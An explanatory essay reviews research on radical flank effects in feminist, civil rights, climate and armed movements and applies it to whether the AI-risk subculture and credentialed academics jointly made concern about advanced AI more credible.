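# Radical flanks and the division of labor in social movements, and the case of AI risk

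## What is a radical flank, and what is being claimed about AI risk?

A radical flank is a group that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest of its movement in its beliefs, demands or tactics. The moderates are the groups in the same movement whose aims and methods those outsiders find more acceptable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how the radicals' actions affect the moderates. The effect is positive when the moderates gain support, money or influence because of the radicals, and negative when they lose it. The idea grew out of research on feminism and civil rights. It also bears on the more recent history of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobel laureates and heads of government now discuss this possibility, which once preoccupied a small internet subculture.

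The American political scientist Jo Freeman used the phrase "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) summarizes her finding that radical groups, including lesbian and socialist feminists, strengthened the bargaining position of mainstream reformers such as the National Organization for Women (NOW).

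In the 1980s the sociologist Herbert Haines made the phrase into a research term, "radical flank effect", and tested it on the funding of civil rights organizations. His encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, describes a process involving radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. In this account, a group is radical or moderate depending on how much legitimacy the relevant outsiders grant to its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. Radicalism therefore depends on the audience, and it can change while the group stays much the same. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book on the civil rights movement, gives the NAACP as an example. White Americans had once thought it radical, but Haines placed it second from the moderate end in a line of seven organizations. It had long held the aims it pursued in the 1960s, such as integrated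 schools and a protected right to vote.

A radical flank could make moderates look more reasonable, because the audience compares them with the radicals, or more extreme, because the audience groups them with the radicals. Psychologists have long studied both processes, which are called contrast and assimilation respectively. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, call assimilation "guilt by association". The same radicals could set off both processes at once in different people, so knowing that a movement has a radical flank is not enough to tell whether the flank helps.

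Dividing a movement into radicals and moderates is a simplification. *Waves of Contention* (2015), a study of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, adds a conservative flank, which eases contact with state officials, and describes the moderates as a bridge between that flank and the radicals. A professor who advises a ministry in private and one who signs public warnings may both count as moderates here, though they do different jobs.

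### Beliefs, demands and tactics

Chenoweth and Schock draw three criteria from the literature for separating radicals from moderates. The first is method. Scholars usually rank nonviolent direct action as more radical than conventional politics, and violence as more radical than either. The second is how much change a group wants, from reform up to revolution. The third covers belief, ideology, rhetoric and willingness to compromise, so a group with an exclusive ideology or an uncompromising stance ranks as more radical.

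A group can score high on one of these and low on another. To avoid mixing up methods and goals, Chenoweth and Schock studied only campaigns that aimed to remove a government, win national liberation or secede, and asked what happened when an armed group operated alongside them. The "moderates" in their study, for example, are trying to bring down a regime and are moderate only in that they are unarmed.

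Freeman (1975) had noticed something similar among feminists. She distinguished an older branch of the women's movement, made up of national organizations such as NOW with officers and bylaws, from a younger branch of small, informal groups of five to thirty women. People called the older branch "reformist" and the younger one "radical", but Freeman thought the labels were uninformative. Some "reformist" platforms would have changed society beyond recognition, while some "radical" groups concentrated on love, sex, children and personal relationships. The radical branch mostly did educational work. If she was right, the real difference between the branches was how they were organized.

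The early AI risk subculture held radical beliefs but used conventional tactics. Its members thought that machines might become more intelligent than humans and that such machines could, by default, destroy humanity. They acted on these beliefs by writing essays and papers, holding conferences and asking for donations, and did not block roads or occupy laboratories.

This affects how much the research on flanks can tell us about AI risk, because much of it concerns tactics. Chenoweth and Schock studied armed groups. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, define a flank by tactics, demands or beliefs, but the flanks in their experiments differ from the moderates only in their methods. Simpson and colleagues did separate agenda from tactics. They described to some participants a group that wanted to end all human use of animals and to others a group that wanted better farms,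 each with either peaceful or disruptive methods. They found that tactics, rather than agenda, drove the gain in support for the moderates. None of the three studies isolates a flank with strange beliefs and ordinary behavior. If Simpson and colleagues' result carries over, a subculture of that kind would have produced rather little contrast with the moderates. It may not carry over, because an unfamiliar belief about the end of the world differs from an ambitious demand about farming.

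### The two groups

A "committed subculture" here means a group with its own forums, vocabulary and norms that works on a cause for years without outside recognition. In the case of AI risk, it consists of the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the people around them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and AI, opened in 2009.

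The credentialed academics are people whose positions, publications or prizes give them credibility with an audience before they make an argument. They include Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who published *Superintelligence* in 2014; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The groups are not cleanly separated. For instance, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have written a book chapter together, which complicates any account that treats the groups as two separate causes.

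### Credibility with whom?

Credibility is a particular audience's readiness to take a claim seriously. An audience can do this without believing the claim. For example, a funder may pay for research on a danger she thinks improbable. The audiences that matter for AI risk are AI researchers, funders, officials and the public. They may disagree about who is credible, and also about who is radical, since on Haines's definition that too depends on the audience. A philosophy chair at Oxford may impress an official but not a machine-learning engineer, and a wealthy donor who reads LessWrong may find Yudkowsky more persuasive than any professor. Any claim that the subculture made AI risk more credible therefore needs to specify the audience, because it could be true of funders and false of AI researchers in the same year.

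### Three claims that run together

Someone who credits both groups with the rise of AI risk as a concern could mean that the subculture made the academics look moderate. This is the radical flank effect in the strict sense. It depends on how an audience perceives the two groups, so it can occur even if the academics use nothing the subculture produced. But the audience must know about both groups. An official who had never heard of LessWrong could not have thought Russell moderate by comparison with it.

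A different claim is that the groups divided the labor, with each supplying what the other lacked. This can work without the audience comparing the groups or even knowing that the radicals exist. Freeman (1979), in *Resource Mobilization and Strategy*, gives the reasoning. Expertise, status, and access to networks and decision makers are specialized resources. Only a few members need to have them, and the returns from adding more such members diminish quickly. Any participant can give time and commitment, which Freeman defines as a willingness to take risks or put up with inconvenience. In her tally for the early 1970s, the younger feminist branch had a great deal of time and commitment but no status in the wider polity, while the older branch was short of both but had some access to decision makers.

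In her civil rights example, the work passed from one organization to another. Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination in employment, the movement's main resource against such discrimination was a large number of people prepared to be arrested at sit-ins, and the Congress of Racial Equality most often supplied them. Afterwards the movement needed lawyers, and the NAACP had plenty while the Congress of Racial Equality had few. The NAACP could take over the work without anyone having to look moderate by comparison.

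Freeman's 1975 article comes closer still to the claim about AI risk. New issues tended to surface first in the small groups and the feminist press, and some later became NOW policy. NOW's 1973 resolution for lesbian civil rights, for example, followed three years of argument in the feminist media, the small groups and NOW's own chapters. Freeman judged that NOW would have been less innovative without pressure from the small groups, and that the groups would have had few ways to put their ideas into practice without NOW. She called the relationship symbiotic and thought it typical of movements, perhaps even a condition of their success. The story in which LessWrong developed the arguments about AI risk and professors got them a hearing is roughly the same, with a web forum in place of the small groups and a university in place of NOW, but the resemblance is not evidence that the story is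 true.

The remaining possibility is coincidence. On this account, something other than the two groups changed opinion, most obviously the progress of AI itself, and opinion would have moved about as far without either of them.

A flank effect and a division of labor can also work against each other. The subculture might have supplied arguments and recruits that the academics needed while also embarrassing them in front of their colleagues. Asking only whether it "helped" means asking about the net result of both.

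### The two-by-two comparison

To express that net result, let C(S,A) be the credibility of AI risk with one audience at one date. S is 1 if the subculture exists and 0 if it does not, and A is 1 if the academics are involved and 0 if they are not. This gives four possible worlds, and the central question is how the credibility of AI risk compares across them.

"Better together than either alone" means that C(1,1) is larger than both C(1,0) and C(0,1). If C(1,1) were smaller than C(0,1), the academics would have done better without the subculture, so its net effect would be negative even if it had contributed something.

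Complementarity asks for more. It holds when

C(1,1) − C(1,0) − C(0,1) + C(0,0) > 0.

Rearranging the terms gives C(1,1) − C(0,1) > C(1,0) − C(0,0), which means the subculture adds more credibility when the academics are present than when they are absent. The formula is symmetrical, so the academics also add more credibility when the subculture is present.

The scores in this table are invented, and the two examples differ only in the world that contains both groups.

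| World | First invented example | Second invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group, C(0,0) | 2 | 2 |
| Subculture only, C(1,0) | 5 | 5 |
| Academics only, C(0,1) | 10 | 10 |
| Both groups, C(1,1) | 30 | 12 |

In both examples the subculture alone adds 3 points to the starting score of 2, and the academics alone add 8. If their contributions added up, the two together would reach 13. In the first example they reach 30, and the formula gives 30 − 5 − 10 + 2 = 17, so there is complementarity. In the second they reach 12, which is still better than either group alone, but the formula gives 12 − 5 − 10 + 2 = −1 because the academics would have achieved some of what the subculture contributed anyway.

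If neither group does harm by itself, complementarity guarantees that the two do better together than either would alone. If one of them does harm, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the subculture alone would have led people to ridicule AI risk, pushing C(1,0) below C(0,0). The formula could then be positive merely because the academics limited the damage, even though they would have done best without the subculture. Both conditions therefore need checking.

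Complementarity also depends on the scale of measurement, while "better together" does not. If the two groups in the invented examples had reached 20 together, the formula would give a positive result, because 20 is more than 13. But the subculture alone multiplies the starting score by 2.5 and the academics alone by 5, so someone who thinks in proportions would expect the pair to reach 2 × 2.5 × 5 = 25, and 20 falls short of that. Points on an opinion survey have no natural unit that would settle which standard to use. Dollars granted or researchers hired are easier to defend as units, though they measure credibility only indirectly.

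We can't get all four scores from the historical record. Today's world has both groups. In the early 2000s the subculture existed but few professors had joined the debate. AI was also far weaker then, so we can't tell how much of a low score from those years is due to the lack of professors and how much to the weaker AI. The other two worlds never happened, so their scores have to be estimated from argument, experiments, and movements with a different mix of radicals and experts.

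## How can radicals help or harm the moderates on their own side?

Chenoweth and Schock drew on earlier studies to list eight ways radicals might affect moderates, four helpful and four harmful. Some change what outsiders think of the moderates. Others change how much outsiders stand to lose by refusing the moderates, so they can influence even people who don't change their opinions.

### Opinions of the moderates and their cause

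Contrast also works outside protest movements. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that human-caused climate change was a real problem, Exxon still rejected the idea. Thomas Lyon's book *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010) argues that Exxon's position made BP look moderate.

Assimilation discredits all the challengers and makes it harder for the moderates to attract supporters or build coalitions, so opponents have a reason to encourage it. As Chenoweth and Schock note, governments may call an unarmed movement terrorist, or use agents provocateurs to start the violence that would justify the label.

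Moderates can respond by distancing themselves from the radicals. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) examines the women's groups that sought an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Conflict within the movement helped the moderates, because it let them publicly separate themselves from the radicals and appeal to political elites. Distancing may matter less when the radicals only talk. Deana Rohlinger's 2005 research on the American anti-abortion movement found that moderate organizations could benefit from a more rigid group's extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once such groups used violence.

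Radicals may also widen the range of positions that people are willing to discuss, known as the Overton window. Unlike contrast, this makes the idea itself more respectable, whatever the audience thinks of the moderates. In the United States, collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist labor organizations had mobilized in the early twentieth century. Researchers have described a similar shift in the fossil fuel divestment campaign.

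For AI risk, widening is probably a more plausible mechanism than any that involves disruption. Years of argument by the subculture could have made it easier for a professor to raise the subject of machines destroying humanity. But an unfamiliar subject can also take on the reputation of the first people who discuss it. If that happened, a professor who raised it would have seemed to be one of them.

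### Bargaining under threat

Radicals can also create a crisis that the authorities settle by conceding to the moderates, even if nobody's opinion of the moderates has improved. Haines's 1988 book gives the example of labor unions, which the authorities accepted to stave off workers' demands for control over production.

Lyon's book describes a smaller example of this. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group known for aggressive campaigns against companies, threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests unless it sold more recycled paper. Staples responded by asking the milder Environmental Defense Fund for help. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) cites a later survey, from 2014, of how companies saw such groups. It listed the Environmental Defense Fund as one of three "Trusted Partners" and the Rainforest Action Network among "The Uninvited".

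The Staples campaign involved more than one radical group and one moderate one. San Diego Earth Times' *Forest campaign targeting Staples Inc. escalates* describes a campaign led by two other organizations, the Dogwood Alliance and ForestEthics. LA Indymedia's *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free* (2002) lists the Rainforest Action Network as one of about two dozen coalition members. The threat gave Staples a reason to look for a friendlier partner, but it's hard to say how much the partner, the threat and the rest of the coalition each contributed to what Staples later did.

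Baron, Neale and Rao put the logic into a formal model. Two firms face a confrontational activist, and a cooperative activist can work with only one of them. The firm that gets the partnership makes a concession costing it x, receives an endorsement worth r and escapes the confrontational campaign. The other firm suffers harm h. A firm therefore ends up with r − x if the cooperative activist picks it and −h if not. It prefers the partnership as long as r − x is greater than −h, which means as long as x is less than r + h. If neither firm has an advantage, they bid against each other until

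x = r + h.

Each extra dollar of threatened harm thus gets the moderate activist an extra dollar of concessions. The moderate doesn't have to threaten anyone.

They then ran an online experiment, with 837 usable responses, in which people played the firms and activists in an invented dispute over internet privacy. The endorsement was worth $20. With threatened harms of $30, $45 and $52, the model predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72. The average offers rose with the threat but were $8 to $14 lower than predicted, which Baron and colleagues attribute to the firms' uncertainty about which of them the cooperative activist favored. How extreme people thought the activists were had no significant effect on which firm the cooperative activist chose. The threat could therefore help the moderate even without making the moderate look more reasonable by comparison.

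In the model, moderates also have a reason to fund radicals. In the experiment, a $10 contribution from the cooperative activist raised the threatened harm by $15. About two-thirds of participants in that role contributed, even though their instructions didn't mention that doing so would bring them better offers. Donors can do the same by funding both radical and moderate groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund.

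The model makes the doubtful assumption that working with the moderate protects a firm from the radical. In another episode that Baron and colleagues describe, Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper supplier's forest pledge, and the Rainforest Action Network protested at Staples stores anyway. A firm has less reason to work with a moderate if radicals will target it regardless.

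This route also works only if the radicals can hurt the target. In the 2000s, the Singularity Institute had no campaign that could threaten a university or an AI company. If it helped the academics then, it must have been by changing opinions or by supplying something they could use.

### Repression that falls on everyone

A threat from radicals can provoke punishment instead of concessions, and the authorities may punish moderates too. Governments usually have the advantage in a violent contest. Unarmed movements do better when repression "backfires", meaning that violence against peaceful people turns the public and outside supporters against the government. An armed flank makes this less likely by giving the government an excuse for repression. It also makes even peaceful protests more dangerous, so fewer people turn up.

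Armed groups have sometimes protected unarmed ones. In 1964 the Deacons for Defense and Justice, a Black militia in Louisiana, guarded the local chapter of the pacifist Congress of Racial Equality, and it later protected Martin Luther King Jr. on a march. But such protection depends on the authorities or local attackers backing down.

In science, moderates can also be punished for what radicals do, though less harshly than by arrest. If one grantee embarrasses a funder, the funder may close the whole program, and the moderates lose their funding along with the radicals.

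### When does distancing pay?

In a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled the moderates' problem as a game. The moderates first choose whether to distinguish themselves clearly from the radicals. The outside actor they lobby, such as a government, then chooses whether to make concessions. If it refuses, its strength determines what happens next. Gupta sorted the outcomes by who gains.

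| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals gain | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement radicalizes and drives moderates away (negative flank effect) |
| Radicals lose | The moderates win mild concessions (positive flank effect) | The whole movement grows weaker |

Her positive effect is narrower than Haines's, because a gain that the two groups share goes in a separate cell.

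A concession goes to the moderates alone if they have distanced themselves from the radicals, and to the whole movement if they haven't. A strong actor that refuses to concede represses everyone in either case. A weak actor that refuses can't do this, so the radicals take over the movement if the moderates had distanced themselves, and the movement wins as a whole if they had stayed with the radicals.

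The payoffs below are invented, on the assumption that conceding to the whole movement is much worse for the outside actor than satisfying only the moderates, and somewhat better for the moderates.

| What happens | Cost to the outside actor | Payoff to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| It concedes to the moderates only | 3 | 4 |
| It concedes to the whole movement | 8 | 6 |
| It is strong and refuses | 5 | −5 |
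| It is weak and refuses moderates who kept their distance | 10 | −3 |
| It is weak and refuses a united movement | 10 | 6 |

A strong actor loses 3 if it concedes to moderates who have distanced themselves from the radicals, 5 if it uses repression, and 8 if it concedes to a united movement. It would therefore concede to the distanced moderates but repress a united movement. As a result, the moderates get 4 by distancing themselves and −5 by staying with the radicals.

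A weak actor would concede in both cases, since it loses 10 by refusing. The moderates then get 4 by distancing themselves and 6 by staying, so distancing is a mistake.

The moderates often won't know whether the actor they face is strong. If it is strong with probability p, staying with the radicals has an average payoff of −5p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 11p. Distancing has a payoff of 4 either way, so it is the better choice when p is greater than 2/11, or about 18 percent. Even a fairly small chance of repression justifies distancing, because repression hurts the moderates so much.

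Distancing works here only because it makes conceding to the moderates a small loss for the actor. If that loss were 6 rather than 3, a strong actor would repress everyone and distancing would achieve nothing, though a weak actor would still concede.

The outside actor also has to believe that the moderates are separate from the radicals. In a 2001 handbook for citizen groups, Charles Dobson observed that new moderates have to denounce their extremist counterparts, and that the most astute will quietly encourage "responsible extremism" while doing so. This may give them the benefits of both positions, but only as long as the encouragement stays secret.

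### Haines and the money for civil rights

The best-known evidence for a positive effect comes from Haines's 1984 article and 1988 book. Haines argued that the turmoil caused by militant Black activists was indispensable to Black progress, whereas many people believed that these activists had provoked a white backlash that hurt the rest of the civil rights movement. His main measure was "exogenous income", the money that organizations received from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations, corporations, government and individual donors. If the radicals had hurt the moderates, the moderates' outside income should have fallen.

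The book covers the years 1952 to 1970 and ranks seven organizations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). By Morgan's summary, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, funding for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income.

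Morgan objected mainly to the data. Haines had estimated or lacked 46 percent of the income figures, partly because the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality would not release their full financial records. His figures for moderate organizations such as the NAACP, which matter most for his claim, were much more complete. The gaps are a bigger problem for any estimate of how much money moved from one part of the movement to another. Morgan also complained that Haines didn't explain how he chose the seven organizations. They include neither the Black Muslims nor the Black Panthers, though Haines gave both groups an important part in making moderates acceptable.

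Better accounts would not have settled what caused the rise. Moderates' income began to grow in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC and about nine years before "Black Power" became a national slogan, so later radicals can't explain why the growth began. Publicity about segregation could have raised income across the whole movement in the early 1960s. The divergence after 1965 looks more like a flank effect, since it matches Gupta's cell in which moderates gain and radicals lose. But SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality were changing in those years, and donors could have stopped giving to them because they disliked the change, whether or not they then gave to the NAACP.

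The Ford Foundation's records show how hard it is to separate the explanations. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of Ford's domestic program spending to 40 percent between 1965 and 1970. The foundation had new leaders, and program staff were pressing for more support for racial justice, which might have raised the grants without any help from radicals. But Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that by far the largest grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and that one program officer described a preference for "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street". That preference sounds much like contrast. Perhaps the new leaders decided to spend the money and the unrest influenced who received it.

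Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act, the Economic Opportunity Act, the Voting Rights Act and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, which Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, during what he called an unprecedented racial crisis. Since the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League, he read them as concessions to the moderates. The Black Panther Party, however, can't have helped to pass any of the four laws, because Huey Newton and Bobby Seale didn't found it until October 1966.

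Income is also a poor measure of political success, as Chenoweth and Schock point out in criticizing Haines. They cite a 2015 study by Omar Wasow of thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s. Wasow found that being near violent protest led a higher share of voters to choose Republicans, while more frequent nonviolent protest led voters to support Democrats. The same riots could therefore have increased the NAACP's income and reduced the number of its allies in Congress.

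### Armed groups beside unarmed campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock studied success directly, using 106 campaigns from many countries between 1900 and 2006, all of which relied mainly on nonviolent methods. They counted a campaign as successful only if all its stated aims were met within a year of its peak and it had clearly contributed to that result. They also recorded whether an armed group had emerged from within the campaign or existed separately in the same country.

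| Armed group | Campaigns | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |

Overall, 46 percent of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank succeeded. The 14-point gap between these campaigns and the others was not statistically significant. The gap was larger for armed groups from within a campaign, but it was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Chenoweth and Schock then ran ten regressions that adjusted in different ways for factors such as democracy, state capacity, population and turnout. The estimated effect of an armed flank was negative in all ten, but it was never statistically significant.

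A rough 95 percent interval around the raw gap runs from 33 points worse with an armed flank to 4 points better. The data are compatible with serious harm or a small benefit, though not with a large average benefit, so they don't show that armed flanks make no difference.

Chenoweth and Schock did find that campaigns with an armed flank were smaller, with about 50,000 participants at their peak compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often. The armed groups may have frightened people away. Small campaigns may also have been more likely to develop armed flanks, to make up for their lack of numbers, and Chenoweth and Schock considered this perhaps the most troubling problem with their results.

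Chenoweth and Schock looked at four campaigns in which the armed groups had not arisen from low turnout, to see whether helpful and harmful effects were canceling out. In the Philippines, a communist insurgency made the unarmed opposition to Ferdinand Marcos more attractive to the middle class and to the American government. Marcos also used the insurgency to justify repression, and they judged that the two effects may have offset each other. In Burma in 1988, they found no clear benefit. The regime treated unarmed protesters as a security threat, like the rebels it was already fighting, and some young people who fled the crackdown joined the rebels.

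Two of the four cases are from South Africa. In the campaign of 1952 to 1961, the study found all four harmful mechanisms and none of the helpful ones. In the struggle of 1983 to 1994, it found a weak positive effect. White students, churches and foreign supporters preferred the unarmed movement to the armed one, while the African National Congress's culture of resistance helped bring people into the streets. By then its armed wing mostly attacked physical facilities and avoided white civilians. The study found no clear evidence in any of the four cases that armed groups had created the decisive crisis or protected unarmed protesters.

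William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) seems to suggest the opposite. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged the status quo between 1800 and 1945. About 49 percent succeeded, meaning, as Fuller explains it, that they won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Groups willing to use force and violence tended to do better than the others.

But that result concerns the groups that used force, and a radical group can win its own demands without helping the moderates on its side. Chenoweth and Schock report that Gamson found less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests, which is consistent with the later study. The finding about force is also open to question, since groups that are already winning may be more willing to fight. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data in 1980 and concluded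 that aspects of the political context mattered more than the characteristics of the groups.

### Conditions for a positive effect

The average may hide both helpful and harmful cases. The best-supported condition for radicals to help is that they are clearly separate from the moderates. Gupta's game gives a reason for this, and Texas is an example. In the Philippines, the Catholic Church backed the unarmed opposition while still criticizing the communists, which would have been harder if the two groups had belonged to one organization. The lower success rate of campaigns whose armed flank came from within also fits this pattern, though with 29 cases against 19 the difference could easily be chance.

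The journalist Chris Mooney reported two more conditions in a 2013 article on the protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The first is momentum, since a government may grant moderate reforms to quiet the radicals when change looks likely anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the effect harder to prove, because the moderates might well have gained without any radicals. The second is low polarization, since a strong opposing side can use the radicals to discredit the whole movement.

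The effect of radicals may also depend on timing and on how much discretion officials have. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in 2004 that radicals help most at the height of a movement's activity, before it has won concessions, and may damage the moderates' image once the movement declines. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, found that the flank effect grew stronger and hurt the businesses when regulators had wide discretion, but reversed and helped the businesses when regulators had little.

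The last proposal concerns how strong the radicals are. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak flanks make the center of a movement look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. A strong flank also makes it harder for the center to deny responsibility for what the radicals do. The evidence comes from the Israeli settlement movement in the West Bank. Weak flanks helped expand Israeli control of territory in 1967–1983 and again from 1997. A strong flank in 1990–1996 hurt the settlers' reputation, electoral prospects and geographical spread. Three periods in one movement are limited evidence, particularly since Israeli politics changed in many other ways between them.

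The AI risk subculture is hard to place on this scale. In the early 2000s it was small and had little money, which would make it a weak flank. But so few professors were involved that it was also most of the movement, and an outsider who heard about AI risk would probably have heard about it from the radicals.

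## What do experiments and surveys show about the effect?

In historical cases the radicals, the moderates and the political situation all change together, so it is hard to tell what the radicals caused. Experimenters can avoid this problem by describing one moderate group in the same words to everyone, varying what people learn about a second group, and comparing the answers.

### A moderate group beside a radical one

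Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,772 people from an American online panel. Participants first read about one activist group, whose agenda and tactics could each be radical or moderate, and answered questions about it. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. In the moderate version, the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the radical version, it blocked traffic and poured the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases its activists advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the second group, on a seven-point scale, was 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest.

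The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderates averaged 73.15 on a 100-point scale when the radicals used these tactics, compared with 69.31 when the other group was peaceful.

To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The standard deviations were 1.68 and 1.72 in the first experiment and 27.71 and 27.84 in the second, so the gains are

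(5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14

(73.15 − 69.31) / 27.78 ≈ 0.14.

This effect is small. If the answers followed a bell curve and you picked one person at random from each condition, the person who had read about radical tactics would be the more supportive of the two about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The radicals also lost more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

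Contrast seems to explain the effect. People who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. But Simpson and colleagues measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so some people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. The climate experiment also found slight evidence of assimilation. When the analysis controlled for how much support people thought the moderates had from others, radical tactics had a negative effect on people's own support.

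Two features of the design limit what the result shows. Participants read about the groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues say may favor contrast. With a longer gap, people might carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates. Everyone also read about two groups, so the experiments measure the effect of replacing a second moderate group with a radical one, not the effect of adding a radical group where there was only one moderate group.

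### Tactics and agendas

The early AI risk subculture held radical beliefs but used conventional methods, so the results for agendas are more relevant to it than those for tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, while the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. This difference had no significant effect on any attitude toward the second group. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda made people identify somewhat more with the moderates but did not increase support for them.

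A radical agenda reduced support for the animal rights radicals from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the loss that radical tactics caused. The moderates barely benefited.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, because actions have already happened and groups write mission statements to make a good impression. Another explanation is that the agendas may not have been radical enough. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised ratings of how radical the group's tactics were by 46 points, while the radical agenda raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. If the moderates' gain were proportional to these differences, the radical agenda should have raised their support by about 2.2 points. The actual gain was about 0.5 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from −2.2 to 3.2. This result is consistent both with the agenda having no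 effect and with it having a little over half the effect of the tactics.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The groups in these experiments were unfamiliar to the participants, but a study in November 2022 covered two that most British people knew. That month, activists from Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab, a research organization that studies protest, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of the same people just after it. The journal version of the study is Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Simpson also ran the experiments above.

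The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The rise alone is weak evidence of an effect, because COP27, the United Nations climate conference, opened the day before the protests began and was in the news throughout. Comparing individuals provides better evidence. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

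That link is too weak to explain the whole rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying that by the coefficient of 0.09 gives a predicted increase in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. Even if the link is entirely causal, growing awareness of the radicals explains about a third of the increase, and something else, perhaps the conference, explains the rest.

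The link may not be causal, because awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't randomly assigned. People who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. Social Change Lab answers that such people should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they didn't. Support for climate policies rose across the sample, but increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This argument has some force, but news from a climate conference could have improved people's opinion of a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy. Social Change Lab also concedes that asking about the two groups back to back may have sharpened the contrast between them.

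### Experiments with other results

Dasch and colleagues found a much larger gain in one experiment and no clear gain in another. The first had 485 British participants and used an invented campaign for greener catering at a university. When the smaller of two groups harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the larger, peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher than when both were peaceful. The second had 455 American participants and used a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group gained a statistically insignificant 0.16 standard deviations. Instead, the violent group had less support when paired with a peaceful group than when paired with another violent one.

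Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history might explain the difference. In the fracking article, the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, while the catering article mentioned no such split. In the catering experiment, people supported the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, but they also rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme, which fits badly with contrast.

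In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found no effect. The approximate intervals in this table show that the sample was large enough to cast doubt on a gain of 0.50 but far too small to rule out one of 0.14. The table counts only participants in the conditions compared.

| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain, in standard deviations | Rough 95% interval |
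|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, catering | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

Four of the five results are compatible with a gain of around 0.14. The exception is the first catering experiment, whose result probably overestimated the effect or depended on something particular to its story.

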